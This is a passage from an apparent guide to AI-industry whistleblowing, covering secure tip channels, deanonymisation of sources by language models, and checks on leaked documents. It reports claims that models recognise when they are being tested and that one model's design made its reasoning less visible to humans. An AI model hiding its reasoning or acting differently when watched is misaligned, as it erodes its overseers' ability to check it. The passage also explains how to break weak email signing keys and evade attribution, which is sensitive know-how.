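- He told the council that humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. This is a forecast, so nobody can check it yet.
- He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is a claim about his colleagues, and anyone can ask them. The three researchers confirmed it for themselves and, in Marks's case, for developers more widely. But people who agreed with Coxon had more reason to reply than people who did not, so the replies don't show how common the belief is. Nor do they show that it is correct.
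- He said that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in public than in private, as CTech reports. Internal messages could support this, but Coxon did not publish any.
- He told Mills that models know when people are testing them and that researchers see this daily. Test records could confirm it.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of any specific breach. A regulator who read his post would find a reason to worry but no particular test or decision that they could investigate.

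Coxon gave his name, which removed any doubt about who was speaking. It may also have helped people to judge his motives. He still owned OpenAI shares when he accused the company of recklessness, so his warning went against his remaining financial interest. But naming himself could not settle the argument about his forecast. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior House Democrat speaking anonymously said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

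### The OpenAI dismissals

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to audit it. Wang was a programme manager.

The first reports gave little detail. According to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026), an unnamed person told Bloomberg that the three had given company information, some of it about how OpenAI builds its systems, to an outside group that tests AI models.

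The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account later in October, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises. The inquiry reportedly began after a September article about Astra, an OpenAI model whose design was said to improve its performance but make its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. In September its security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, partly through disappearing messages. This account names an individual researcher, whereas Bloomberg's source had described a testing group.

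OpenAI's public statements about the dismissals are firm but general. The company told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its rules on handling information. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

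The three published a four-page open letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to The Information, the outlet that ran the September article, and denied doing anything improper with METR. They also asked OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor and to go on working with outside auditors. In separate posts, each described the dismissal differently:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
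- Wang said OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it but they never did.
- Balesni said he believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

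On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the three had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter contained 11 groups of questions, with answers due by 13 November. It repeats the report about the phones and the Signal chats but adds no independent evidence of what the messages contained.

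The disappearing messages are weak evidence against the three. Someone passing on secrets would want the messages to vanish, but so would plenty of people who like privacy. Losing the messages also hurts the three if they are innocent, because the messages might have proved it.

The lawmakers' letter sensibly uses the word "apparent." The three say they were doing their jobs and never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. If so, they did not leak anything. They had reportedly campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its models visible, which comes closer to reporting a danger. Neither the open letter nor the lawmakers' letter can settle whether the law would treat them as whistleblowers.

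OpenAI had an earlier, similar dispute in April 2024, when it fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In both cases the public knows who the employees are but can't tell whether they broke the rules, because it hasn't seen the material.

The Astra inquiry also shows that an anonymous source can put other people at risk. If the three are telling the truth, they came under suspicion for a story that someone else gave The Information. They wrote that current employees are now "afraid to speak". If so, fewer genuine reports will come out of OpenAI, and any anonymous report will be a little harder to believe.

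### What to write down at the time

All three former employees would be easier to believe if they could point to a record made at the time. Korbak has an account of a conversation. A note written that evening, recording what OpenAI said and who was present, would support it. An email asking the company to confirm the reason would be better still, because the company would have to answer or visibly decline. Wang's request to the IT department should have left a dated record on OpenAI's systems. Checking Balesni's claim about sensitive details requires comparing the material before and after he edited it.

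The Larkfield tester can prepare for this kind of dispute on the day they learn of the missing test. Their note might look like this:

> I am writing this at 6 pm on 14 May. At today's 3 pm release meeting, Osei, the release lead, said the biology test would not run on version 4.2 because of the launch date. I heard this myself, and Brandt was there too. Brandt told me afterwards that the head of research had approved skipping the test, but I did not hear the approval myself. The decision should be in the 4.2 release checklist, on the release team's drive. I don't know whether another team ran the test.

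Somebody can use the date and time to check the note against calendars and messages. The exact names of the test and the version matter because Larkfield might truthfully reply that it ran a different test, or ran this one on version 4.1. A recipient could question Osei and Brandt. The tester also separates what they heard firsthand from what Brandt told them, so if the head of research turns out to have approved nothing, the tester's own evidence still stands. In the last sentence, the tester admits the most likely way the whole report could be wrong.

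The line about the checklist is probably the most useful, because it lets a regulator ask Larkfield for a specific record. That is harder to answer vaguely than a request for anything relevant. The tester doesn't have to take a copy home, so nobody has to wonder whether the copy is forged.

This only works if the recipient can make the company hand over the record. In September 2026, Rep. Casar's office complained that OpenAI and Anthropic had failed to release logs he had asked for. Casar's party did not control the House, so he could not issue a subpoena himself. A tester who expects to report to someone without subpoena power should assume that the company may withhold the original.

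A chatbot could write the note above in seconds, with any date at the top. To prove the date, the tester can give a copy to a lawyer that week or publish the note's hash. Either step shows that the tester wrote it before losing their job or falling out with anyone over the launch. Confirming what the note says still depends on Brandt, the checklist and the test records.

Raising the problem in writing inside the company creates a record on the company's own servers. Two OpenAI employees did this when they emailed executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack. According to the House Democrats' October letter, OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter from Casar, dated 31 August, did not mention those warnings. The lawmakers could point out the omission because the New York Times had by then reported on the emails. If the employees had raised the matter only in conversation,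 OpenAI could more easily have disputed their account. However, a written warning also identifies its author as a critic before anything leaks.

### Legal advice before copying anything

Copying the checklist can give Larkfield grounds for dismissal that have nothing to do with the missing test. The tester may still feel that copying it is the safest course, out of a reasonable fear that Larkfield could edit or delete it.

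The argument then shifts from what the company did to what the employee did. The public dispute at OpenAI is largely about who shared what with whom, and the company says it acted because of how information was handled, not because of safety concerns. Outsiders may never learn whether that was the real reason. If the Larkfield tester has taken a confidential file, the company will already have a reason to act against the tester.

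A lawyer can tell the tester whether the law protects taking this document, which depends on the country, the contents and the intended recipient. The lawyer may also know a way to provide the same evidence without copying it, such as giving a regulator the file's name and location. The tester needs their own lawyer, because Larkfield's lawyers represent the company. Describing the checklist at the first meeting is safer than bringing it, since handing it over might break a confidentiality agreement. Even the note may contain confidential facts, so the tester should ask how to store it and who may see it.

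The same conversation should cover phones and messages. OpenAI's staff reportedly had to decide in a meeting with the security team whether to unlock their personal phones, and a tester should know their rights before a meeting like that. The tester should also ask before deleting anything, even old chats, because once a dispute looks likely a court may treat deletion as destroying evidence.

Legal advice takes time and often money, and a junior employee may have little of either. If the model ships on Friday, the tester may have to report before a lawyer calls back. The tester can still tell a regulator what they heard and where Larkfield keeps the checklist, without taking it.

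## Choosing a secure channel for a report

The Larkfield tester needs a channel that hides the report from everyone except the recipient. Some channels also hide the fact that the tester contacted anyone. No channel shows that the report is true, and most don't show that the sender works at Larkfield.

### How the main channels work

SecureDrop is free software that news organisations run on their own servers to receive messages and files from anonymous sources. The source installs Tor Browser, which passes internet traffic through several computers so that no single one can link the person connecting to the site they visit. The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page, receives a random codename and uploads their material, which the server encrypts. A journalist downloads the encrypted files, carries them on a USB stick to a laptop that never goes online, and decrypts them there. The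 source can log in later with the codename to read replies.

SecureDrop does not record the source's internet address, but anyone watching the connection can tell that the source is using Tor. Suppose 10 of Larkfield's 1,000 employees use Tor on the company network on the day of a leak. If Larkfield assumes that one of them is the source, each one's chance of being the source rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. SecureDrop's *Before you submit* therefore tells sources to avoid their employer's devices and network, as well as their home internet, and suggests using a busy café that they don't usually visit.

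GlobaLeaks is free software that public bodies, companies and journalists install to run their own reporting sites. The source fills in a web form, attaches files and receives a numerical code, which they use to return and answer questions. A source can do this in an ordinary browser, but if they are on their employer's network, the employer can see which site they visited, though not what they typed.

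The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is a similar form for reporting violations of the AI Act to the EU's AI Office. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), it opened in late November 2025 to people with a professional link to a developer, including employees, contractors and shareholders. They can stay anonymous, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through an inbox. Whether EU law protects them from retaliation is a separate question. The Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is easy to confuse with this one, but it requires a name and contact details.

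On Signal, the source finds a reporter's phone number or username and writes to them, and only the two phones can decrypt the messages. Either person can set a timer that deletes messages from both phones. For the *CoverDrop White Paper*, Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025) interviewed five journalists at the Guardian, who clearly preferred Signal to other digital tools and often asked sources to move to it from SecureDrop. However, Tobitt (2026) points out in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in ‘much higher quality’ of tips* that Signal can let an observer work out that someone is in contact with a journalist, even if the observer can't read the messages.

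The Guardian and the University of Cambridge built CoverDrop to hide the contact as well. It sits inside the Guardian's ordinary news app, and works like this:

1. Every copy of the app sends small encrypted messages to the Guardian after its user closes it, typically about ten minutes later. Nearly all of these messages are dummies.
2. When a source writes a real message, the app sends it in place of the next dummy. Every message has the same length, with room for roughly 800 characters.
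3. The app encrypts the real message twice. The inner layer is for the journalist, and the outer layer is for a server on the Guardian's premises.
4. The server removes the outer layer, discards the dummies, shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch. It adds fresh dummies so that every batch is the same size.
5. The journalist's app downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt every message. This works only for messages addressed to that journalist.

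The app's network traffic looks the same whether or not a reader is a source (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it gives an observer no reason to suspect one reader more than another. The app had a million daily users by September 2025.

An investigator who seizes the phone once also learns little, because every copy of the app creates a locked file of the same size, whether or not the owner has contacted a journalist. Someone who copied the phone's contents at two different times and compared the copies could learn more. The timing of the download might also look suspicious. Luke Hoyland, who leads a team of developers at the Guardian, told Tobitt that quite a lot of people probably download the app to contact the paper's journalists.

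The last option is to report in person. A regulator or newsroom can set aside a room with controlled entry and no phones. The tester leaves their phone at home, travels to the office, shows a staff badge and explains what they know. No message crosses a network, but train tickets and street cameras can still reveal the trip. The secure rooms that house the Guardian's CoverDrop servers have security cameras, and similar cameras at a regulator's office would record a visitor's face. An office in Brussels is also little help to a tester in San Francisco whose company is releasing the model in a few days.

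A visit needs no new technology. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) see the same advantage in whistleblower programmes generally. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, they list such programmes among six ways for states to check that others are following rules on AI. But they think the programmes' effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

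| Channel | What a network observer can learn | What the employer can learn | What the recipient can learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SecureDrop | That the source uses Tor | The same, if the source uses its network | The message, the files and any hidden data in them |
| Web form in an ordinary browser | Which site the source visited | The same, if the source uses its network | The answers and files, and the internet address if the site records it |
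| Signal | That the source uses Signal, and perhaps that they contacted a journalist | Any messages still on the phone, if the source unlocks it | The messages, and the source's phone number if they choose to show it |
| CoverDrop | That the source has the Guardian app | The same, even if it seizes the phone once | The text of the messages |
| Visit | Nothing from the report itself | That the source was away, and perhaps where they went | The source's face and voice, and usually their name |

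The employer's column assumes that the source uses their own device. On a work laptop or phone, monitoring software may record the screen before any encryption. Even on a personal device, a secure channel hides only the sending of a document. If Larkfield logs show that four people opened the release checklist that week, the tester is still on that list after sending it through SecureDrop.

### Why a secure channel authenticates nothing

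A forger can install Tor Browser as easily as an insider can. If both are equally likely to use SecureDrop, a memo that arrives through SecureDrop is no more likely to be genuine than one that arrives by email.

SecureDrop's *Threat Model* assumes that sources act "reasonably and in good faith", and the equivalent document for Hush Line, another tip line, makes a similar assumption. SecureDrop's example of unreasonable behaviour is a source who gives their login details to an attacker, so a forger who keeps their codename secret would count as reasonable by that standard.

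An inconvenient channel might put off some time-wasters. The Guardian makes new CoverDrop users go through several screens first, to discourage spam. Hoyland told Tobitt that messages through CoverDrop were "orders of magnitude better" than those from any other platform. The Guardian also tells sources to include names, places and dates and to separate what they know from what they suspect, and many messages now follow its suggested template. That helps a reporter assess a tip quickly, but a chatbot can follow the template too. The Guardian can't say which stories came from these tips, because that might expose the sources, so outsiders have to rely on its word that the tips are better.

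### What a channel can add to credibility

A secure channel can help a stranger build a record with a reporter, although it can't show that the stranger is trustworthy. The Tor Project's *Tor at the Heart* describes SecureDrop's codename as a lasting pseudonym. If a reporter receives messages in March and June under one codename, the same person probably sent both, but anyone who steals the codename can write as that person.

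Suppose a reporter thinks there is a 10% chance that a codename belongs to a Larkfield insider. The source then gives the dates of two unannounced releases, and both turn out to be right. If an insider would get each date right 90% of the time and an outsider 10% of the time, each correct date has a likelihood ratio of 9. If an outsider's two guesses are independent, the combined ratio is 81, and the reporter's belief rises to 90%. This is evidence that the source has inside access, but not that Larkfield skipped the safety test. This check also takes weeks, a delay that a cryptographic proof of employment might avoid.

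A reporter might also test a source by asking who attended the release meeting, or what the checklist calls the missing test. A chatbot can write a fluent answer for a forger, but it can't supply the right name if that name has never been public. The reporter still needs some way to check the answer, and each detail the source gives could help Larkfield identify the source if it leaks.

Few sources stay anonymous to the reporter. Hugenroth and colleagues explain that a journalist may have to confirm that a source works for the company they are accusing. The source can still be anonymous to the company. The conversation also tends to move to a less protected channel, because CoverDrop can take up to an hour to deliver a message. At the Guardian, reporters can't open SecureDrop themselves and depend on a small technical team to pass messages on.

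The channel also determines what kind of evidence arrives. SecureDrop accepts files of up to 500 MB, including their metadata, which are hidden details such as the author's name and the time of creation. Journalists can inspect the metadata on the offline laptop and then remove it. SecureDrop's *Working with Documents* covers the removal. CoverDrop carries only text, so a reporter has to direct a source with documents to SecureDrop or the post. Original files give a newsroom more to check than a retyped memo, but a forger can edit metadata, and genuine metadata may contain the source's name.

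Files can also change after the source sends them. X41 D-Sec's *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application*, based on tests of SecureDrop's desktop app in February 2026, found that an attacker who had already broken into one component could alter the data passing through it. A source who records a file's hash before sending the file can later show whether the newsroom's copy is the same.

### When deleted messages look suspicious

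Signal users choose whether to set a deletion timer, so an employer can later claim that someone who set one was trying to hide something. Disappearing messages were reportedly part of why OpenAI suspected three of its researchers, whom it had asked to unlock their phones. CoverDrop deletes everyone's messages after two weeks, so a missing message is no evidence of the user's intent.

Either way, the source loses a dated record of the report. A regulator's inbox is better in this respect because the regulator should have a copy, but the source can't delete that copy.

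### Identification by writing style

A source's writing style can identify them even if they hide their internet address. In December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* how well language models could name the author of a single text. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of suspects.

The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, correctly identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been published, so the model could not have memorised the answers. When the researchers gave it a list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. An employer has a similar list in its staff directory, as well as years of emails and chat messages to compare with the tip. The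 researchers did not give the model any such messages.

But these reviewers were researchers, many of whom had published a lot. Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated as completely unfamiliar and 76% of those it rated as very familiar. On the forum site Reddit, it identified who wrote 2% of comments by people who had not recently posted in that forum and 69% of those by people with more than 500 posts there in a year. It also did better with longer texts, identifying who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, although each group had only about 30 stories. A short tip from an engineer who has never published anything is therefore much safer than a long letter from a well-known safety researcher.

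On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence. An employer that relied on answers this accurate would still accuse the wrong person about one time in eight.

Models are also better than people at picking a text's author from a shortlist. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, asked both to identify the author of a scientific text from several experts in closely related fields. Human researchers were right 11% of the time and the models 42%.

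The facts in a message can identify the sender even if the style doesn't. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues gave summaries of people's posts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to AI agents with web access. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 people and wrongly identified 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. These people had openly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, so they were probably easier to find than a careful whistleblower. But the agents also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had partly redacted. A tester who mentions joining the safety team from Zurich in May could be identified in the same way, however well they disguise their prose.

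Rewriting a text with AI helps hide who wrote it, but not reliably. In *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), rewriting reduced a standard score for identifying authors by 60–70% on blogs and reviews. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite a set of private peer reviews, the share that Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 each attributed correctly fell from about 41% to 15%. Rewriting protected famous authors much less. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of 34 stories by writers it knew very well, and still attributed an average of 27.5 after rewriting. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (2026) describes a tool that estimates how identifiable a text is and suggests safer wording, so a source could test a draft before sending it.

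If the tester pastes the report into Larkfield's own chatbot, Larkfield may receive it before the regulator does. A model that runs entirely on the tester's own computer avoids this problem.

Writing style is also poor evidence of who wrote something. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum and asked it to write two comments as that person. For 45% of the 166 accounts that Opus knew and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the real user. A forger could use the same method to make a fake leak sound like a known critic inside the company.

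### Inboxes full of machine-written tips

The reporter Barton Gellman said in the Tow Center's *Newsroom Practices* that he generally answered every SecureDrop submission that was "not essentially empty or pure trolling". That rule is hard to follow when a chatbot can write a hundred detailed, plausible tips in an afternoon.

Anonymous channels have few defences against floods of bogus messages, because a newsroom can't block a sender it can't recognise. Hugenroth and colleagues acknowledge that one person could run many copies of the CoverDrop app and send bogus messages from all of them. They suggest limiting how many messages each internet address can send, and they left out file uploads partly to reduce abuse. A flood could delay genuine tips before a reporter reads anything, because messages that don't fit in one batch have to wait for the next.

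Software that detects AI-written text can help newsrooms sort tips. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people. But a newsroom that discards every tip containing AI-written prose will also discard honest tips from sources who used AI to disguise their writing style.

A newsroom screening tips would do better to ask whether a person came up with the ideas than whether a person wrote the prose. In a smaller sample, Fable 5.2 correctly labelled the ideas as human in 99% of texts that combined a person's ideas with AI prose. But a person can still invent a false accusation and have a chatbot write it up, so this filter would let many forgeries through. The newsroom should also not send confidential tips to an outside AI company to be screened, especially tips about that company.

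In-person visits are the hardest channel to flood with false tips, because someone has to show up for each one. They also make it harder for a forger to consult a chatbot before answering a question.

### How to confirm that a recipient is real

Encryption does not protect a whistleblower if the recipient is an impostor. Russian operators fooled schools in Peru by posing as education officials. An employer looking for a leaker, or a rival looking for secrets, could also pose as a reporter.

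Sources using SecureDrop can compare the address on the newsroom's website with the one in the Freedom of the Press Foundation's public directory. If the two differ, SecureDrop's developers advise sources not to submit anything and to report the mismatch. According to SecureDrop's *Landing Page*, newsrooms in the directory can also get a readable address in place of a long random one, which makes a fake easier to spot.

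CoverDrop does most of this automatically. The app comes with the Guardian's public key and uses it to check the digital signatures behind each journalist's key. The Guardian can also print hashes of its main keys in the newspaper, so readers can check them without trusting the app. The source still has to make sure the app they download is the real one.

Signal has no comparable way to link an account to a newspaper. Anyone can open an account with a reporter's name and photograph, so a source should take the contact details from the newspaper's website and write first. If a supposed reporter makes contact first, the source can ask the newspaper, through its published contact details, whether the account is genuine. Finding articles under the reporter's name is not enough, as the Iranian operators' invented journalists showed. Recognizing a voice on the phone isn't enough either, because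 AI can imitate it.

Official web addresses can be confusing too. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the EU whistleblower tool at an address ending in integrityline.app, rather than europa.eu like the Commission's own pages. A cautious source might reject the real form, or trust a fake one with a similar name. The safest route is to follow the link from the Commission's page about the tool. Before a visit, the tester can look up the regulator's main number, call from a phone that Larkfield does not control, and confirm that the official works there and is expecting them.

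## Checking whether a document is authentic

If the tester's message reaches a genuine reporter with a file attached, the reporter can run several technical checks before phoning anyone. The strongest checks depend on a secret that a forger doesn't have, such as a key on Larkfield's mail server. Weaker checks work only if the forger has made a mistake, which AI tools make less likely.

### Email signatures

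Many mail servers automatically sign the email they send, so an email may be the only digitally signed document an insider has. The method is called DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, and its purpose is to stop spammers from impersonating other senders. Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, set out the standard. Say Osei, Larkfield's release lead, emails the release team and an outside contractor that the biology test won't run on version 4.2. The signature works like this:

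1. Larkfield's server calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of the email's body.
2. It chooses which header lines to cover, usually including From, To, Subject and Date, and signs them together with the body's hash.
3. It adds a line to the email with the signature, Larkfield's domain name and a label, called a selector, for the key it used.
4. The recipient's server uses the domain and selector to find the matching public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names, and checks the signature.

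A reporter can check a saved email's signature again months later. Errata Security (2020), a security blog, does this with a signature-checking add-on for Thunderbird, a free mail program.

If the signature is valid, someone with access to Larkfield's key or mail server signed exactly this content. Crocker and colleagues did not intend DKIM as strong proof of who wrote a message. An assistant or an intruder using Osei's account would also get a valid signature. Even if Osei wrote the message, Osei could be wrong about the test.

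Email threads need particular care. When Brandt replies to Osei, Brandt's mail program copies Osei's message into the reply as ordinary text, which Brandt can edit. Larkfield's server then signs the whole reply, including any altered quotation. To prove what Osei wrote, the reporter needs Osei's original email.

The DKIM signature may also cover only part of the email. A server can be set to sign just the first part of the body, and a forger can then add text at the end and the check will still pass. The reporter should look for that setting and check that the signature covers any header line that matters to the story.

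A screenshot or printout of the email has no signature to check, so the reporter needs the raw message, which most mail programs can save as a file. Forwarding the email in the usual way doesn't work either, because Larkfield's server would sign a new email from the tester quoting Osei. Forwarding would also leave a record of the tester sending it.

Chat exports have no DKIM signature, because chat messages don't pass through a mail server. Even an email between two colleagues may lack one, since the standard requires a signature only before a message leaves the organisation's own systems. The contractor's copy of Osei's email is therefore more likely to have a signature than the release team's copies.

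### The Hunter Biden laptop emails

In 2021 the Washington Post obtained a portable drive that supposedly held data from a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, the son of President Joe Biden. The Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022) reports that two security experts, Matt Green of Johns Hopkins University and Jake Williams, examined the drive independently. Between them they verified nearly 22,000 of its nearly 129,000 emails by their signatures.

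The experts could not verify the other 107,000 or so emails, but those may still be authentic. The experts found no clear evidence of tampering anywhere on the drive. That finding is weaker because people had handled the drive in ways that damaged important files, and Williams noted that several pieces of evidence useful for detecting tampering were missing.

The paper therefore also checked emails against outside sources. Emails about office space that Biden had rented matched Swedish government records, others matched bank documents from Senate investigators, and the paper confirmed some with other people who had received them. These checks also work on unsigned emails, but they take much longer per email.

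CBS News commissioned its own forensic review. According to Snopes (2022), the examiners saw no evidence that anyone had added inauthentic data to the copy they reviewed. They relied partly on the volume of everyday files, such as voicemails and images of identity documents, which they thought would be difficult or impossible to fabricate. That argument is weaker now that AI can produce thousands of plausible files in an afternoon. Even before that, the volume of files couldn't rule out that someone had added a few forgeries to a genuine collection.

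### Old, weak and published keys

To check an old email, a reporter needs the public key that was in use when the server signed it. Organisations replace their keys, and the old ones then usually disappear from DNS. ZK Email's *The DKIM Public Key Archive* (2024) describes an archive of about a million keys. The project collected most of them by querying a million popular domains, which cost $360 in computing. Anyone who uses the archive has to trust that the project recorded the keys correctly.

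ZK Email can also recover a lost public key from two emails signed with it. In the earlier toy example of RSA, the signer's secret number was 7 and the public numbers were 3 and 33. A memo with fingerprint 4 had the signature 16, and one with fingerprint 5 would have the signature 14. Suppose the 33 is lost. (The other public number is rarely lost, because nearly all real signers use 65,537.) Multiplying three 16s gives 4,096, and subtracting the fingerprint 4 leaves 4,092. Multiplying three 14s gives 2,744, and subtracting 5 leaves 2,739. Both results must be multiples of the missing number, and the largest number that divides both is 33.

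At least one of the two emails should come from someone unconnected with the source. A forger who supplied both could sign them with a key they had generated themselves, and the calculation would recover that key.

Short keys are a bigger danger, because a forger who breaks one can produce valid signatures. *Outdated DKIM keys are easy to crack*, by SIDN, the organisation that runs the Dutch .nl domain, describes a survey by the software developer Andreas Wulf, who found that 1,726 of 476,617 DKIM records used keys shorter than 1,024 bits, the current minimum. He then broke a 512-bit key in under four days on a server that cost about €8 to rent, according to heise's *Emails*. Most mail services rejected his forgeries because the key was too short, but some accepted them. CERT/CC, a centre that tracks software vulnerabilities, notes that the 2011 standard doesn't require software to reject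 short keys.

Some longer DKIM keys can also be guessed. *DKIM was introduced at a very unlucky time* (robin, 2026) found that 96 of the million most popular domains, including one belonging to a government's health department, still used keys made with faulty software from 2006 to 2008. The fault left only 32,768 possible keys of each type on each kind of computer, so a forger can try them all.

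Keys of 1,024 bits are also becoming less trustworthy, and heise reports that almost half of the keys in Wulf's survey were that size or smaller. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics chips to break an 896-bit RSA number in September 2026. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that two months later Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made 1,024-bit signatures easier to forge, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. A reporter should therefore check the key's length as well as the signature, even for an old email, because a forger who breaks a 2015 key today can use it to sign a new email dated 2015.

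Some security experts want email signatures to stop serving as proof of authenticity once the email is old. In Cryptography Engineering's *Ok Google*, Green argues that a DKIM signature needs to work only for the hours or days that an email takes to arrive, and that signatures that last for years help blackmailers prove that stolen emails are genuine. He therefore wants Google to replace its signing keys regularly and publish the old secret ones. Anyone could then forge an old Gmail message with a valid signature, so the signature would be almost no evidence that the message was genuine.

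Others have put the idea into practice. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) released a tool that replaces keys and publishes the old ones, and the owner of rya.nc has been replacing keys and publishing the old ones for their own domain for more than three years. Specter, Park and Green go further in *KeyForge*, proposing signatures designed so that anyone can forge them later.

Green's privacy argument is good, since most stolen email exposes no wrongdoing. But journalists have used these signatures to check leaks since at least 2016. If Larkfield began publishing its old keys, it would have a respectable privacy reason for doing so, but the tester would lose the best evidence that an old email is genuine.

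The raw email can also expose the source. Its headers record the route it took and often the mailbox it reached, so a copy from the tester's inbox may name the tester. Crocker and colleagues warn that a sender who gives each message its own selector can learn when someone checks the signature by watching for the DNS lookup. Looking up the key in an archive would avoid this, but an archive is unlikely to have a key that Larkfield made for a single message.

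### Proofs that a website served a page

Some of the most useful internal documents are web pages, such as Larkfield's release checklist. The tester's browser confirms that it has reached Larkfield's site, but this check gives the tester no proof to show a reporter. The browser and the site share the keys that protect the page in transit, so the tester could use them to fabricate a record of the visit.

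TLSNotary and similar tools solve this by adding a third party, called a notary. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The tester's computer and the notary open the connection to the site together, and neither can complete it alone.
2. The page arrives, and only the tester can read it.
3. The notary signs a short code that fixes the page's contents without revealing them.
4. The tester gives the reporter chosen parts of the page, and the reporter checks them against the notary's signature and the site's public key.

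In another version, which *TrustedARI* (2026) calls proxy mode, the third party relays the encrypted traffic between the two sides. Neither version requires changes to the website, so Larkfield doesn't have to cooperate.

The proof shows that Larkfield's site served this text, but it doesn't show who wrote it. If everyone on the release team can edit the checklist, a dishonest team member could insert a false line, make the proof and then delete the line. A tester and a notary working together could also fake the entire proof. The newsroom could prevent that by acting as the notary, but it would then have to be in contact with the source while they viewed the page.

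If the proof includes the time of the visit, Larkfield can compare that time with its record of who opened the checklist. In proxy mode, the visit would also reach the site from an unfamiliar address. The tester has to make the proof while they still have access, which may mean running unusual software on the company's network.

### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp, like a published hash, shows that a file existed by a certain time. The tester sends the file's hash, but not the file itself, to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs the two together.

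A forger can timestamp fakes too. Someone posing as an insider could timestamp 30 memos in March, each giving a different June release date, and later publish the one that turned out to be right. A reporter can defeat this by insisting on seeing the memo itself before June.

Timestamps are more useful when combined with DKIM. If the tester timestamps Osei's signed email this week, the email will still be good evidence after Larkfield publishes the key or somebody breaks it. Green accepts in his post that this works but considers it largely beside the point, because his main worry is thieves who steal years of old email at once. It could matter a lot to a whistleblower who receives one damning email today. Publishing the timestamp, however, reveals when the source had the file, which could lead Larkfield to the source if only one person opened the checklist that afternoon.

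### Content credentials

Content credentials do for photographs, video and some other files roughly what DKIM does for email. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, publishes the standard. A camera or editing program that supports it attaches a signed record of how it made or changed the file. If someone later alters the file with software that doesn't support the standard, the signature no longer matches.

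A valid credential on a photo of a memo shows that a particular kind of camera took the picture, but not that the memo is genuine, because a forger can print a fake memo and photograph it with the same kind of camera. A missing credential proves very little, since many cameras and office programs don't add one and a screenshot doesn't preserve it. A credential may also include the time, the device or an account name, so a source should inspect it before sharing the photo.

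### Metadata and known genuine documents

A Word document is a compressed folder of smaller files, which can record the author's name, the template, and the dates it was created and last changed. Word can also add random numbers that mark editing sessions. If two documents share several of these numbers, one probably began as a copy of the other, or both came from the same original. A PDF usually records which program produced it.

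A file's metadata is good for catching careless forgers. A memo dated March looks suspicious if the program that made the file came out in May. But the memo may still be genuine, because someone could have saved it as a PDF in June, which would give the file a June date.

Clean metadata is weaker evidence because a forger can edit it, or can change one sentence in a genuine Larkfield memo and leave the template and most of the editing history intact.

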